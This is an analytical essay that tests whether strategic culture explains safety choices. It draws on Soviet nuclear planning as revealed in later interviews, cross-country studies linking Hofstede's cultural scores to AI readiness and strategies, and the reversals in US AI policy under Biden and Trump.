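In June 1968 the head of the main Soviet missile research institute told a Defence Ministry council that the country could not win a nuclear war, even by striking first. In 1972 the leadership took part in an exercise that began with a simulated American attack. In the scenario, the attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of industry. Officers then handed Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, a button to launch a practice retaliation. Danilevich, who was there, remembered that Brezhnev was pale and sweating and asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. By Danilevich's account, the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise.

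This is hard to reconcile with Pipes's account, because leaders who expected to win a nuclear war would presumably have wanted to practise fighting one. But Danilevich also told Hines that the military suppressed or softened such studies to protect morale, and that people accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for military intelligence, said that ideology required an official belief in victory. Pipes was therefore describing a real official doctrine, but he mistakenly thought that the top leaders relied on it.

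Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, and in 1982 he promised not to use nuclear weapons first. These public statements didn't establish Soviet intentions at the time, because a leader planning a surprise attack would have had reason to say the same. The academy lectures are better evidence, since they were meant for Soviet officers. They show little confidence in winning a nuclear war, but also that Soviet forces trained to fight one if deterrence failed.

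The memory of Hitler's surprise attack in June 1941 influenced Soviet planning, and it comes up throughout the interviews. But Soviet leaders drew different lessons from it. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, concluded that the Soviet Union should be ready to strike as soon as the enemy prepared to, rather than wait "to be struck on the head". Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted missiles that could survive an attack and hit back. At a meeting near Yalta in 1969, the leadership adopted Keldysh's approach, with the support of Dmitrii Ustinov, who had run Soviet arms production in 1941. Grechko signed the decision but delayed carrying it out for years. An analyst who knew only that the 1941 attack had influenced the Soviet elite could have predicted either position.

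Hines thinks American analysts went wrong partly because they assumed Soviet leaders agreed with each other. The analysts also quoted doctrine from the 1950s and 1960s as if it were still in force. The Harvard Crimson's *An Impossible Dream*, from 1980, for example, traced Soviet strategy to a 1959 judgement that nuclear weapons had become decisive in war, and described the armed forces as still acting on it. By then, according to the interviews, the General Staff had spent most of a decade losing faith in nuclear weapons as a way to win battles.

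Better forecasts were possible without secret testimony. In *Risk and Uncertainty in Soviet Deliberations About War*, Lambeth (1981) looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in past crises and how they trained and managed their troops. He found that this evidence made the more ominous parts of Soviet doctrine somewhat less alarming.

### Would a nuclear war have stayed limited?

Snyder's forecast did better, at least about what Soviet planners thought. They rejected the American idea of escalating step by step, and their declared policy was a massive response to any nuclear attack. But their beliefs were already changing when he wrote. From 1976 the General Staff included a phase of limited nuclear strikes in its view of a future war, and from 1978 it debated how to answer a small American attack, such as whether to respond to 20 strikes with 15 or 30. One plan sent six missiles to targets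 in Europe and two to the United States, so that the Americans couldn't treat the war as Europe's alone. The planners expected this phase to last a few days at most, and Danilevich admitted that they had no idea whether it would work.

Kataev insisted that the political leadership never accepted limited use. Hines then asked him what Brezhnev's inner circle would really have done if three American missiles had hit remote military targets in Siberia. Kataev, who had worked close to that circle for 18 years, was silent for a long time and then said, "I just don't know."

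So nobody can say whether Soviet leaders would have held back, and Snyder's own caveats allowed for either answer. In *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, written before the interviews, Warner (1989) similarly concluded that the Soviets rejected the idea of a highly limited nuclear war but controlled their weapons tightly enough to fight with restraint if they chose to. Many other analysts were slower to notice the change. In *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, McConnell (1985) described a widespread Western view that Soviet doctrine had barely changed since the early 1960s.

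Even where Snyder was right, culture may not be the reason. A realist who knew no Russian history could have made the same forecast from geography and the balance of conventional forces. A nuclear war limited to Europe would have been limited mainly from an American point of view, and Soviet officers feared that even small exchanges would reach their own territory. Harold Brown pointed out that the Soviet Union had more conventional forces in Europe and so didn't need limited nuclear options. Threatening a massive response was also a sensible way to deter a small attack, whatever the leadership privately intended.

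### Who wanted all those missiles?

Much of the case for Soviet aggressiveness rested on the weapons the Soviet Union built. It produced far more missiles, and far more types of them, than deterrence seemed to need, and American analysts assumed that the military had ordered them for a purpose. Many of the people Hines interviewed said that the defense industry, rather than the military, decided what to build.

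At the 1969 meeting near Yalta, for example, the leadership had to choose between two new missiles from competing design bureaus, and chose both. At one point the rocket forces had ten different missiles for the same mission. When Aleksei Kalashnikov, who ran missile and nuclear tests, proposed cutting them to two or three types, Ustinov refused because he feared unemployment. On another occasion a factory director asked Ustinov, by then defence minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what the army would do with them, the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them.

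This is almost purely bureaucratic politics, and it undermines attempts to infer beliefs from arsenals. Some of the witnesses were generals who had lost arguments with industry and had an obvious motive to blame it for the waste. But Kataev and others who worked for the defence industry's side gave much the same account. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not fully persuaded. Nobody has shown how large the arsenal would have been if the generals had had their way.

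American weapons also influenced the Soviet arsenal, mostly its quality. After the United States developed multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets, the Soviets hurried to copy them. Yet CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on the agency's estimates, found that analysts hardly ever considered that Soviet intentions might depend partly on what the United States did. For example, Soviet engineers counted a missile silo as destroyed if an explosion disabled it even temporarily. By that standard, the American silos in satellite photographs looked badly protected, so the engineers concluded that the Americans must intend to fire first. Both sides were mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other reasoned as they did, and were misled by a technical standard for damage that had nothing to do with national attitudes to war.

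| Forecast or claim | Score | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet strategic thinking clashed with American ideas of limited nuclear war (Snyder) | Right | The General Staff moved some way towards those ideas after 1976 |
| Soviet leaders might not show restraint in a real nuclear war (Snyder) | Undecided | No such war took place |
| Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war (Pipes) | Wrong | Politburo papers might show more confidence than the interviews do |
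| The Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority (Team B and others) | Right | Officials said they wanted it for security, since they thought parity unstable |
| The Soviet Union would lead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1982 (Pipes) | Wrong | It did lead in some, such as the number of launchers, but not in accuracy |
| The build-up was part of a plan to fight and win (Team B) | Undecided, but probably wrong | Marshall's doubts about the role of industry |

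Six scores are too few for a reliable success rate, and they aren't independent, since the third and the last rest largely on the same witnesses. They do show that the bolder cultural claim did worse. It used one belief to explain doctrine, weapons and willingness to fight, when different people controlled each of these in the Soviet Union.

The errors affected American nuclear policy. A member of Team B later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that a second panel under President Carter also concluded that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war, and that this led Carter to issue a new targeting directive, PD-59. American officials meant the directive to strengthen deterrence, but Soviet officials told Hines that they had read it as a plan to kill their leadership in a surprise attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that the United States meanwhile answered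 the Soviet missile programme with a massive build-up of its own.

Snyder came to distrust the way people used his concept of strategic culture. In a 1990 essay subtitled "Caveat Emptor", he wrote that he had introduced the term to describe a way of thinking that had outlived the conditions that produced it. He advised analysts to try other explanations first and to turn to culture only for what those could not explain. Had Pipes followed that advice, he would have examined who ordered the missiles before considering what the Russian peasantry had learned from history.

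### How the Soviet Union controlled its own weapons

Forecasts about AI often concern safety choices, so Soviet precautions against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use are a closer parallel than Soviet war plans. Soviet leaders were strict about these precautions, though someone who had accepted that they were unusually ready to bear losses might have expected them to be careless. In the 1960s crews needed two or three hours to fit warheads to their missiles, plus time for fuelling. Akhromeev said that in the early 1970s the General Staff set out to gain absolute control over nuclear weapons, and that by the middle of the decade it was confident it had. If an enemy was about to overrun a nuclear site, the standing procedure was to destroy the weapons rather than fire them.

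Soviet rulers took these precautions partly because they feared accidents, but also because the Party had never fully trusted its army. Stalin had much of the officer corps shot in the 1930s, and in 1957 Khrushchev dismissed Marshal Zhukov, the country's most famous soldier, accusing him of trying to free the army from Party control. A general who could launch nuclear weapons on his own authority could start a war or threaten the leadership. The precautions made the rest of the world safer and also kept the Party in power. In the early years, the security police guarded many of the warheads.

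Concern for regime survival therefore predicts the strictness better than national risk appetite does. It also fits the state's carelessness elsewhere. The state ran reactors with a known design flaw at Chernobyl, where one exploded in 1986, because the flaw hadn't looked like a threat to the leadership before then. A cultural analyst may reply that the Party's distrust of soldiers was itself a lasting, shared belief. That seems fair, but the belief was about rivals at home, so analysts who studied only Soviet attitudes to foreign enemies would have missed it.

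Strict control meant that an American strike on Moscow might prevent any retaliation, because only Moscow could order a launch. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch 2% of its missiles, while the rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10%. The Soviet Union responded with a system usually known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Command missiles in heavily protected silos would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the ordinary missiles below. The United States had similar command missiles. Soviet designers also worked on a trigger for the system. Once leaders had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors that detected the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack would fire the command missiles without further human action.

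Sources disagree about whether the Soviets ever deployed this automatic trigger. Kataev and General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of control systems for the rocket forces, told Hines that it was in service. Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design it, told Hines that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Danilevich said that the Soviets had found such systems too dangerous and unreliable. Later accounts describe a compromise in which the sensors would alert a small crew in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

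Leaders who trusted Perimeter would have had less reason to launch in a panic over a radar warning that might be false, so the system is not proof of recklessness. It reduced the risk of one kind of mistake but increased the risk of another. The people involved disagreed about that trade-off, and a forecaster could not have used "the Soviet attitude to risk" to predict which of them would prevail. Perimeter was so secret that former insiders still contradicted each other about it after the Soviet Union collapsed, so a Western forecaster in 1980 had little chance of getting it right.

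### Helping a rival to be safe

A rival's safety also depends on what it can learn from others. The United States developed coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when states share such technology. Since an unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere could start a war, a state has a selfish reason to help even an enemy prevent one. Ding finds that this shared interest isn't enough. The idea of a lock is easy to pass on, and American officials told the Soviets about it in the 1960s. More complex systems depend on knowledge that engineers can't fully write down, so helping with them requires experts from both countries who have worked together and trust each other.

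China's experience fits this pattern. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from the Americans, who led in every part of the field. But in the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with the locks, and accusations of Chinese spying soon ended most contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Official cooperation on protecting nuclear materials later resumed but has since stalled again. In July 2026, NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held a meeting of experts near Beijing, partly to keep discussion going (NTI, 2026). The obstacles to cooperation were political distrust and fear of giving away secrets, not Chinese indifference to safety.

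The same difficulty arises with AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the nuclear locks as a precedent but warns that technical help might make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer. It suggests that sharing ways to manage risks or report incidents may be a safer option. A method for making an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes the system more useful, including to an army, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

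### From missiles to models

Some of the Soviet lessons should apply to AI. Outsiders still infer intentions from things they can count, but a large number of Chinese models or data centres may reflect the ambitions of companies and provincial officials, as surplus Soviet missiles reflected the needs of factories. Fear of losing control at home may still lead rulers to regulate a dangerous technology strictly, though they will pay most attention to the dangers that threaten them personally.

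Other parts of the Soviet comparison apply poorly to AI. The Soviet state owned all its warheads and the factories that made them, so a decision in Moscow could change how the whole arsenal was guarded. Private companies build most frontier models, and once a company publishes a model's weights, no government can secure all the copies. A forecast about the Soviet Politburo would therefore have covered nuclear safety fairly well, but a forecast about Chinese AI safety needs to cover developers as well as the Chinese Politburo.

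Information about AI also goes out of date faster than information about the Soviet military did. A Soviet missile took 10 to 15 years to develop, and the General Staff revised its doctrine over a similar period, so an analyst could rely on information several years old and still be roughly right. AI companies replace their models within months, so Chinese officials' beliefs in 2024 about the dangers of AI may have been about much weaker systems than today's.

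Forecasters today have one advantage over Pipes and Snyder. Chinese companies publish technical papers, their researchers argue in public, and anyone can test an open-weight model to see which safeguards it has. Forecasters can therefore check what developers are doing within weeks of a release. This evidence helps much less in determining what China's leaders believe, and most experts on Moscow failed to work that out about Soviet leaders.

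## Comparing many countries: does culture track AI policy?

Forecasters could check their beliefs about the Soviet Union only because its officials later agreed to talk, and that check covered one country. AI policy can be compared across many countries, because nearly a hundred governments have published national AI strategies and social scientists have scored many of those countries on measures of culture. If culture shapes AI policy, countries with similar cultures should tend to adopt similar policies, even when they differ in wealth and power.

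### What Hofstede measured

Most of this research uses scores from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed questionnaires filled in by IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. Each country gets a score, usually from 0 to 100, on several dimensions. Power distance is how far people accept that power is distributed unequally. Individualism is how far they put personal autonomy before group cohesion. Uncertainty avoidance is how far they are uncomfortable with ambiguity and prefer rules. Three other dimensions cover competitiveness (which Hofstede called masculinity), long-term orientation and indulgence.

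The scores have well-known weaknesses. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) uses them but acknowledges that they rely on data from a single company and treat culture as static. The scores for China are weaker still, because Hofstede had no IBM survey from the mainland and estimated the original ones. He also asked about work, such as whether employees were afraid to disagree with their boss, not about enemies or the use of force. His scores therefore measure national character rather than strategic culture in Johnston's sense.

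Hofstede warned against treating uncertainty avoidance as the opposite of risk appetite, though writers often do. Someone who can't bear ambiguity may accept a familiar danger, or gamble to end the suspense. Uncertainty avoidance should instead predict a demand for rules, so countries with high scores should regulate AI more. The table compares Hofstede's published scores with AI regulation in seven countries.

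| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | AI rules | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 100 | Binding EU law | Yes |
| Japan | 92 | Mostly voluntary guidance | No |
| South Korea | 85 | Binding national law | Yes |
| United States | 46 | No general federal law | Unclear |
| China | 30 | Binding national rules | No |
| Denmark | 23 | Binding EU law | No |
| Singapore | 8 | Mostly voluntary guidance | Yes |

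Seven hand-picked countries are weak evidence, but a strong effect should have produced more than three matches out of six. Greece and Denmark are near opposite ends of the cultural scale but have the same AI law because both belong to the European Union.

### Readiness is not policy

Researchers have more often studied whether culture correlates with "AI readiness", an index of how well prepared a government is to use AI in public services. Komatsu and colleagues compared the two in 61 countries. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, readiness had a correlation of 0.55 with individualism, 0.47 with long-term orientation, −0.38 with power distance and −0.31 with uncertainty avoidance. When the researchers put all six cultural dimensions in the study into one equation, only individualism and long-term orientation remained statistically significant. The equation accounted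 for 55% of the variation in readiness.

The result is weak evidence about safety choices, because a government that is ready to use AI may regulate it strictly or hardly at all. The equation also underestimates readiness in the two highest-ranked countries. The United States ranks first and Singapore second, although their individualism scores are 91 and 20. From Hofstede's scores, the equation predicts a readiness of about 72 for the United States and 71 for Singapore, but their actual readiness scores are 87 and 84.

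Komatsu and colleagues did not control for income, and they recommend that future studies do so. Rich countries tend to be individualist, and they can also afford data centres and skilled officials. The standard correction for a third variable is:

corrected correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between individualism and readiness, r₂ between individualism and income, and r₃ between income and readiness. In the study, r₁ is 0.55. If, for illustration, r₂ is 0.65 and r₃ is 0.8, the corrected correlation is about 0.07, and the apparent effect of culture almost disappears.

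Some economists argue that individualism helped make countries rich by encouraging innovation. If they are right, correcting for income removes part of culture's real effect. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the cultural score adds nothing to the forecast if income predicts readiness just as well.

### Looking for combinations of traits

A simple correlation measures one trait at a time, but a trait might matter only in combination with others. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, is a method for finding such combinations.

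1. **Score the countries.** The researcher decides how far each country belongs to a set such as "high uncertainty avoidance", from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside), and does the same for the outcome, such as "high AI readiness".
2. **List every combination.** Two traits that can each be high or low make four combinations, and six traits make 64. Each country goes with the combination that fits it best.
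3. **Check how reliably a combination goes with the outcome.** For each country, the researcher takes the smaller of two scores, its membership in the combination and its membership in the outcome. The sum of these, divided by the sum of the memberships in the combination, is called consistency. If three countries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on the combination and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on the outcome, consistency is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. Researchers often require at least 0.8.
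4. **Drop traits that make no difference.** If individualist countries are ready for AI whether their power distance is high or low, power distance drops out.

James Denford, Gregory Dawson and Kevin Desouza applied this method to 33 countries. *The hidden driver of AI success*, from Desouza's university, the Queensland University of Technology, summarises the results. Half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and several combinations led to high or low readiness. Low uncertainty avoidance helped research, for instance, while Italy combined high uncertainty avoidance with low indulgence and did poorly.

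These results are less surprising than they look, because 33 countries are very few for this method. When the analysis includes all six dimensions, at least 31 of the 64 possible combinations contain no country, and many of the others contain only one or two. If a coin toss decided whether each country was ready for AI, about half of the combinations with two countries would look perfectly consistent because both countries got the same result. Italy is a single case, and its combination of traits could be a coincidence.

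Culture predicted readiness far better than it predicted AI strategies, which is the more important finding for forecasters. QUT describes the strategies as often aspirational and shaped by imitation, political cycles and comparison with other countries. Even researchers who believe strongly in the importance of culture found only a loose link between it and the strategies.

The same team's earlier results were mixed. In *National AI Strategic Plans for the Public versus Private Sectors*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2024) used QCA to analyse the plans of 34 countries and found them consistent with national culture. Countries that were both collectivist and focused on tasks rather than people tended to write more detailed plans. But in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) recalled finding "relatively few similarities across culturally similar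 countries" and suggested that AI might still be too immature for the similarities to show.

In their 2023 comparison, they rated each plan high, medium or low on six aspects, such as data management and the ethics of algorithms. The United States was rated high on all six and Canada low on all six, although their Hofstede scores are close (46 and 48 on uncertainty avoidance, 40 and 39 on power distance, 91 and 80 on individualism). The type of document may partly explain the difference. Canada's 2017 strategy was mainly a programme to fund research, so there was little reason to cover data exchange or tourism in it.

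The method has the same weakness in China's case. Denford and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that China was devoting "very little energy" to limiting AI's possible harms, though their own ratings put its plan in the highest group for AI governance. By then China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, none of which appear in its 2017 plan.

QCA can also test explanations that leave culture out. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) compared eight countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out why some govern AI centrally and some spread the work among local governments, companies and others. They found that rich countries with strong AI research tend to decentralise, while rich countries with weak research tend to centralise. Income and research capacity mattered more than the level of ethical risk. But they had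 only eight countries to cover the eight possible combinations of these three factors. They also counted open AI models as a sign of decentralised governance, and countries with strong research naturally release more of them. The study shows that these factors can explain the pattern without culture, but it doesn't show that culture would add nothing.

### Three great powers, three cultures

*Orchestrating Power* (*Systems*, 2025) connects culture more directly to great-power competition. It calls its method a qualitative comparative analysis, but it compares three case studies without using the steps above. It classifies countries as individualist or collectivist, and as "flexible" (open to change) or "monumentalist" (proud and attached to fixed values). On this scheme, the United States is individualist and monumentalist, China is collectivist and flexible, and Russia is collectivist and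 monumentalist. It proposes that culture affects how much risk state institutions tolerate and how willingly they work with private companies, which in turn affects how well a country innovates.

The article ranks the United States first in digital technology, China second and Russia far behind. Russia fits the hypothesis that collectivist and monumentalist countries innovate least. The United States fits less well. As an individualist and monumentalist country, it should have innovation driven by an elite and a system that adapts less easily, but the case study describes a decentralised, bottom-up industry that adapts quickly. The case study attributes much of this to American individualism and leaves out monumentalism, which does not fit the outcome.

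With one country for each type, nobody can separate the effect of the type from that of everything else about the country. Russia's economy is about a tenth the size of America's, and that alone could explain much of its weakness in AI. *Orchestrating Power* itself notes that the Soviet Union led the early space race and later fell behind, which is puzzling if cultures change slowly. The paper also puts South Korea in the same cultural group as China. Comparing how those two governments treat their AI companies would be a better test, because the countries share a type but have different political systems.

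Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* that China's "Sage-King" tradition, an ideal of wise rulers guiding society, gives strong state leadership of AI its legitimacy. Comparing China with Taiwan, which also has a Confucian heritage, would again help test this claim. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already suggest that a state can lead AI development without that tradition.

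### Comparing the strategies themselves

Other researchers look for national differences in government documents instead of using cultural scores. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found that 95 countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They coded 74 strategies available in English, including updated versions from the same country, by marking which goals, methods and principles each contained. Of the 74, 71 supported national research, 68 endorsed ethical use of AI and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 had human rights goals, and fewer than 30 emphasised legislation and regulation.

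Culture can't explain what nearly all countries have in common. It might explain their differences over human rights or regulation, but so might a country's political system or its membership of a regional body. For example, Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies closely matched the African Union's continental strategy.

If governments copy each other's AI policies, a comparison of those policies has fewer independent cases than countries. If twenty neighbouring countries with similar cultures all adapt one template, the copying will look like an effect of culture. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after the scientist Francis Galton, who raised it as an objection to comparative anthropology in 1889.

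Differences between countries' AI documents can be misleading too. Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) point out in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* that governments react to each other's AI policies, and that official narratives often try to express a distinct national "brand". A Chinese document may emphasise harmony because Beijing wants to sound different from Washington.

*How countries write their AI futures*, a comparison by Antoine and Chalmers for LSE Business Review, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, such as ethics, growth and public services, and sorted them into four groups. It found no American, European or Chinese bloc. China's strategy was grouped with those of India, Japan, Estonia and Peru, among others, America's with those of Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden, and Germany's with Saudi Arabia's. These groups would be hard to predict from national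 culture.

Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan to place the United States on their map. They add that a shorter set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. American culture can't have changed much between the two documents, but their purposes differed.

### Do Chinese people take more risks?

Psychologists have tested national risk appetite directly. In a study published in 1998, Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for various risky investments and how risky each one seemed. The Chinese students offered more than the Americans, but they also saw less risk in the same investments. Once Weber and Hsee accounted for this difference in perception, the groups had similar attitudes to the risk they perceived.

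In a second study, from 1999, Chinese students took more risks than American students with investments, but not in medical or academic decisions. Both groups had expected the Americans to take more risks. That stereotype was wrong about investments and would also have been wrong about medical decisions.

Hsee and Weber called their explanation the cushion hypothesis. In a more collectivist society, relatives and friends are more likely to help someone who loses money, so a bad investment really is less dangerous. Chinese students could therefore take more financial risk without being more willing to suffer losses.

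This doesn't transfer well to state policy. A government that loses control of a dangerous AI system has no equivalent of a family to rescue it. If anything, the hypothesis implies caution about catastrophes, because a disaster that strikes everyone at once also strikes the people who would otherwise help. The closest parallel is a state-backed company that takes risks because it expects a bailout, and a forecaster could predict that risk-taking from the company's finances.

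The distinction between seeing less risk and tolerating more is still useful in forecasting. A serious accident should change Chinese policy if officials are calm about AI because they think an accident is unlikely, but change it much less if they see the danger clearly and accept it. Surveys that measure only whether people like AI can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do Japanese people love robots?

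One of the best-known cultural claims about technology is that Japanese people welcome robots because in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, objects as well as living things can have spirits. Friendly robots in Japanese comics supposedly had the same effect. Japan adopted factory robots early and in large numbers, so for a long time the claim seemed to fit the evidence.

In a 2007 study, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure negative attitudes towards robots among 467 people from seven countries. The Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese weren't especially positive. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. They also used a test of automatic associations, which makes it harder to give socially desirable answers. The Japanese staff had much more experience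 with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both associated weapons more with robots. The researchers concluded that factors other than attitude, including economic structure and government policy, better explained why Japan had adopted so many robots.

These samples were small and unrepresentative, but they are better evidence than comic books. Japan also had large car and electronics industries and a shortage of workers, conditions that lead other countries to use robots too. In 2023, South Korea, Singapore, China and Germany all had more robots per factory worker than Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Any love of robots also hasn't kept the Japanese from worrying about AI. Komatsu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 70% of Japanese respondents were concerned about its negative outcomes.

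The popular account went wrong by inferring an attitude from a purchase and then finding a tradition to explain the attitude. People make the same mistake when they infer that Chinese people love AI from how quickly Chinese companies release models.

### Public excitement and regulation

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) presents the largest regular comparison of public attitudes to AI, a survey of 32 countries. The polling company found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford's AI Index has taken its national comparisons from earlier rounds of this survey, so citing both may mean counting the same answers twice.

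Excitement and nervousness aren't opposites, however. Across the 32 countries almost equal numbers of people reported each, and many reported both.

Countries with more enthusiastic populations do not consistently regulate AI less, as we would expect if enthusiasm led governments to tolerate more danger. Chinese people are among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world, but their government has binding national rules on generative AI. Americans are more nervous, but have no comparable federal law. Europe fits the expected pattern, with a nervous public and a strict law, but South Korea also has a general AI law, even though it is in a region where people are enthusiastic about AI.

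One pair of countries can't disprove a statistical tendency, and much of Chinese AI regulation concerns political content rather than physical danger. But anyone who inferred from the survey that Beijing would leave AI unregulated would have been wrong. Policy may instead shape public attitudes, if people feel more comfortable with AI because they believe their government has it under control.

It is also hard to separate culture from prosperity in the survey results. According to Ipsos's *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covered an earlier round in 30 countries, excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook. If so, the optimism should fade after a long slump. In China and some other countries, the people who answer Ipsos's online surveys are also more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

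Forecasting a country's safety choices requires knowing the views of the people who make them, but even a perfect survey would measure only the public's views. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, and they see intelligence reports and economic plans that the public never sees. American leaders face voters, but most voters choose a party for reasons other than AI, and companies with a large stake in the rules constantly lobby those leaders.

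Ipsos found that public attitudes jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have barely moved since. American policy changed direction after 2023, so public attitudes can't explain much of the change.

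## Comparing a country with itself: reversals in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Strategic culture changes slowly by definition, so it can't by itself explain why American AI policy reversed twice in under three years. Public opinion has trouble explaining this too. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it 15 months later. Sixteen months after that, he signed an order to set up government testing of new models.

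Countries differ in wealth, language, constitution and history, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. Within one country these stay nearly fixed for a few years, so an analyst can concentrate on what did change, such as the party in power or the capability of AI models.

However, a constant belief can produce changing policy if it includes a rule about when to change, as the Ming officials' ranking of strategies did. A cultural account of AI policy could therefore be consistent with a reversal, if the rule had been stated beforehand. One such rule would be that Americans leave a technology alone until it frightens their security agencies.

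### Competing traditions

Defenders of the cultural approach can also reply that a nation holds several traditions at once. Walter Russell Mead, in *Special Providence* (2001), described four in American foreign policy, including a Hamiltonian one centred on commerce and a Jacksonian one centred on honour and physical security. The sociologist Ann Swidler argued in "Culture in Action" (1986) that culture is like a tool kit, from which people choose different tools at different times. On this view, culture sets the range of options, and other factors determine which one a country chooses.

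This is probably a more accurate description of how culture works, but it predicts less. Suppose a government has ten possible AI policies, all equally likely to someone who knows nothing about its culture. If its traditions rule out seven, each of the other three has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/10, and seeing the government choose one of them gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favour of the cultural account. If the traditions rule out only one policy, the ratio falls to 1.1, which is very weak evidence. A nation with four well-established traditions will rarely have ruled out much. Even a narrow range of policies doesn't indicate when a government will adopt one of them, and if elections decide which tradition prevails, a forecaster needs to follow the elections.

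This version can still be proved wrong if someone states the limits in advance. For the United States, one reasonable limit is that Washington will rely on companies' promises and won't require them to get permission before releasing a model. That fits the familiar American preference for private enterprise over state direction, and events could contradict it.

### Biden's order and its revocation

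The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to safety measures that included testing by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October.

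The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains that timing better than party control does, because Democrats had held the White House since January 2021. Lobbying didn't stand in the way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked a Senate committee in May 2023 to require licenses for the most powerful models. Rivalry with China mattered to Biden's officials, who had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who recalled that in private those officials calculated every move to keep China from winning. But the extra paperwork they gave American companies suggests that rivalry wasn't their only concern.

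Trump promised during the campaign to repeal the order, as Responsible Statecraft reported before he returned to office, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model the same day. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the promise came first, though David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the model proved Trump right to rescind the order. Here party control predicted the change months in advance. Company lobbying may have influenced the promise, since Trump's supporters included technology investors who opposed AI rules, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

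Agency interests explain little about the revocation, but they partly explain what survived it. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but the center kept testing models that companies submitted voluntarily.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the new approach as a programme. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the plan's premise of a "race to achieve global dominance" and its call to dismantle unnecessary regulation. In December 2025 Trump extended the policy to the states with an order to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge. The Justice Department then set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

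The plan's stated reason was rivalry with China, but the same rivalry had led Biden's officials to try to keep advanced chips from China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Trump's administration resumed the sale of certain Nvidia chips there the summer it published the plan, which angered national security experts in Washington. Company heads also disagreed about chip sales. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls selling the chips "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD accepts controls on the best chips but sees an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Amodei competes with Chinese developers and Su sells chips, so their commercial interests predict their positions better than a shared belief in the race does.

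### Trump returns to testing

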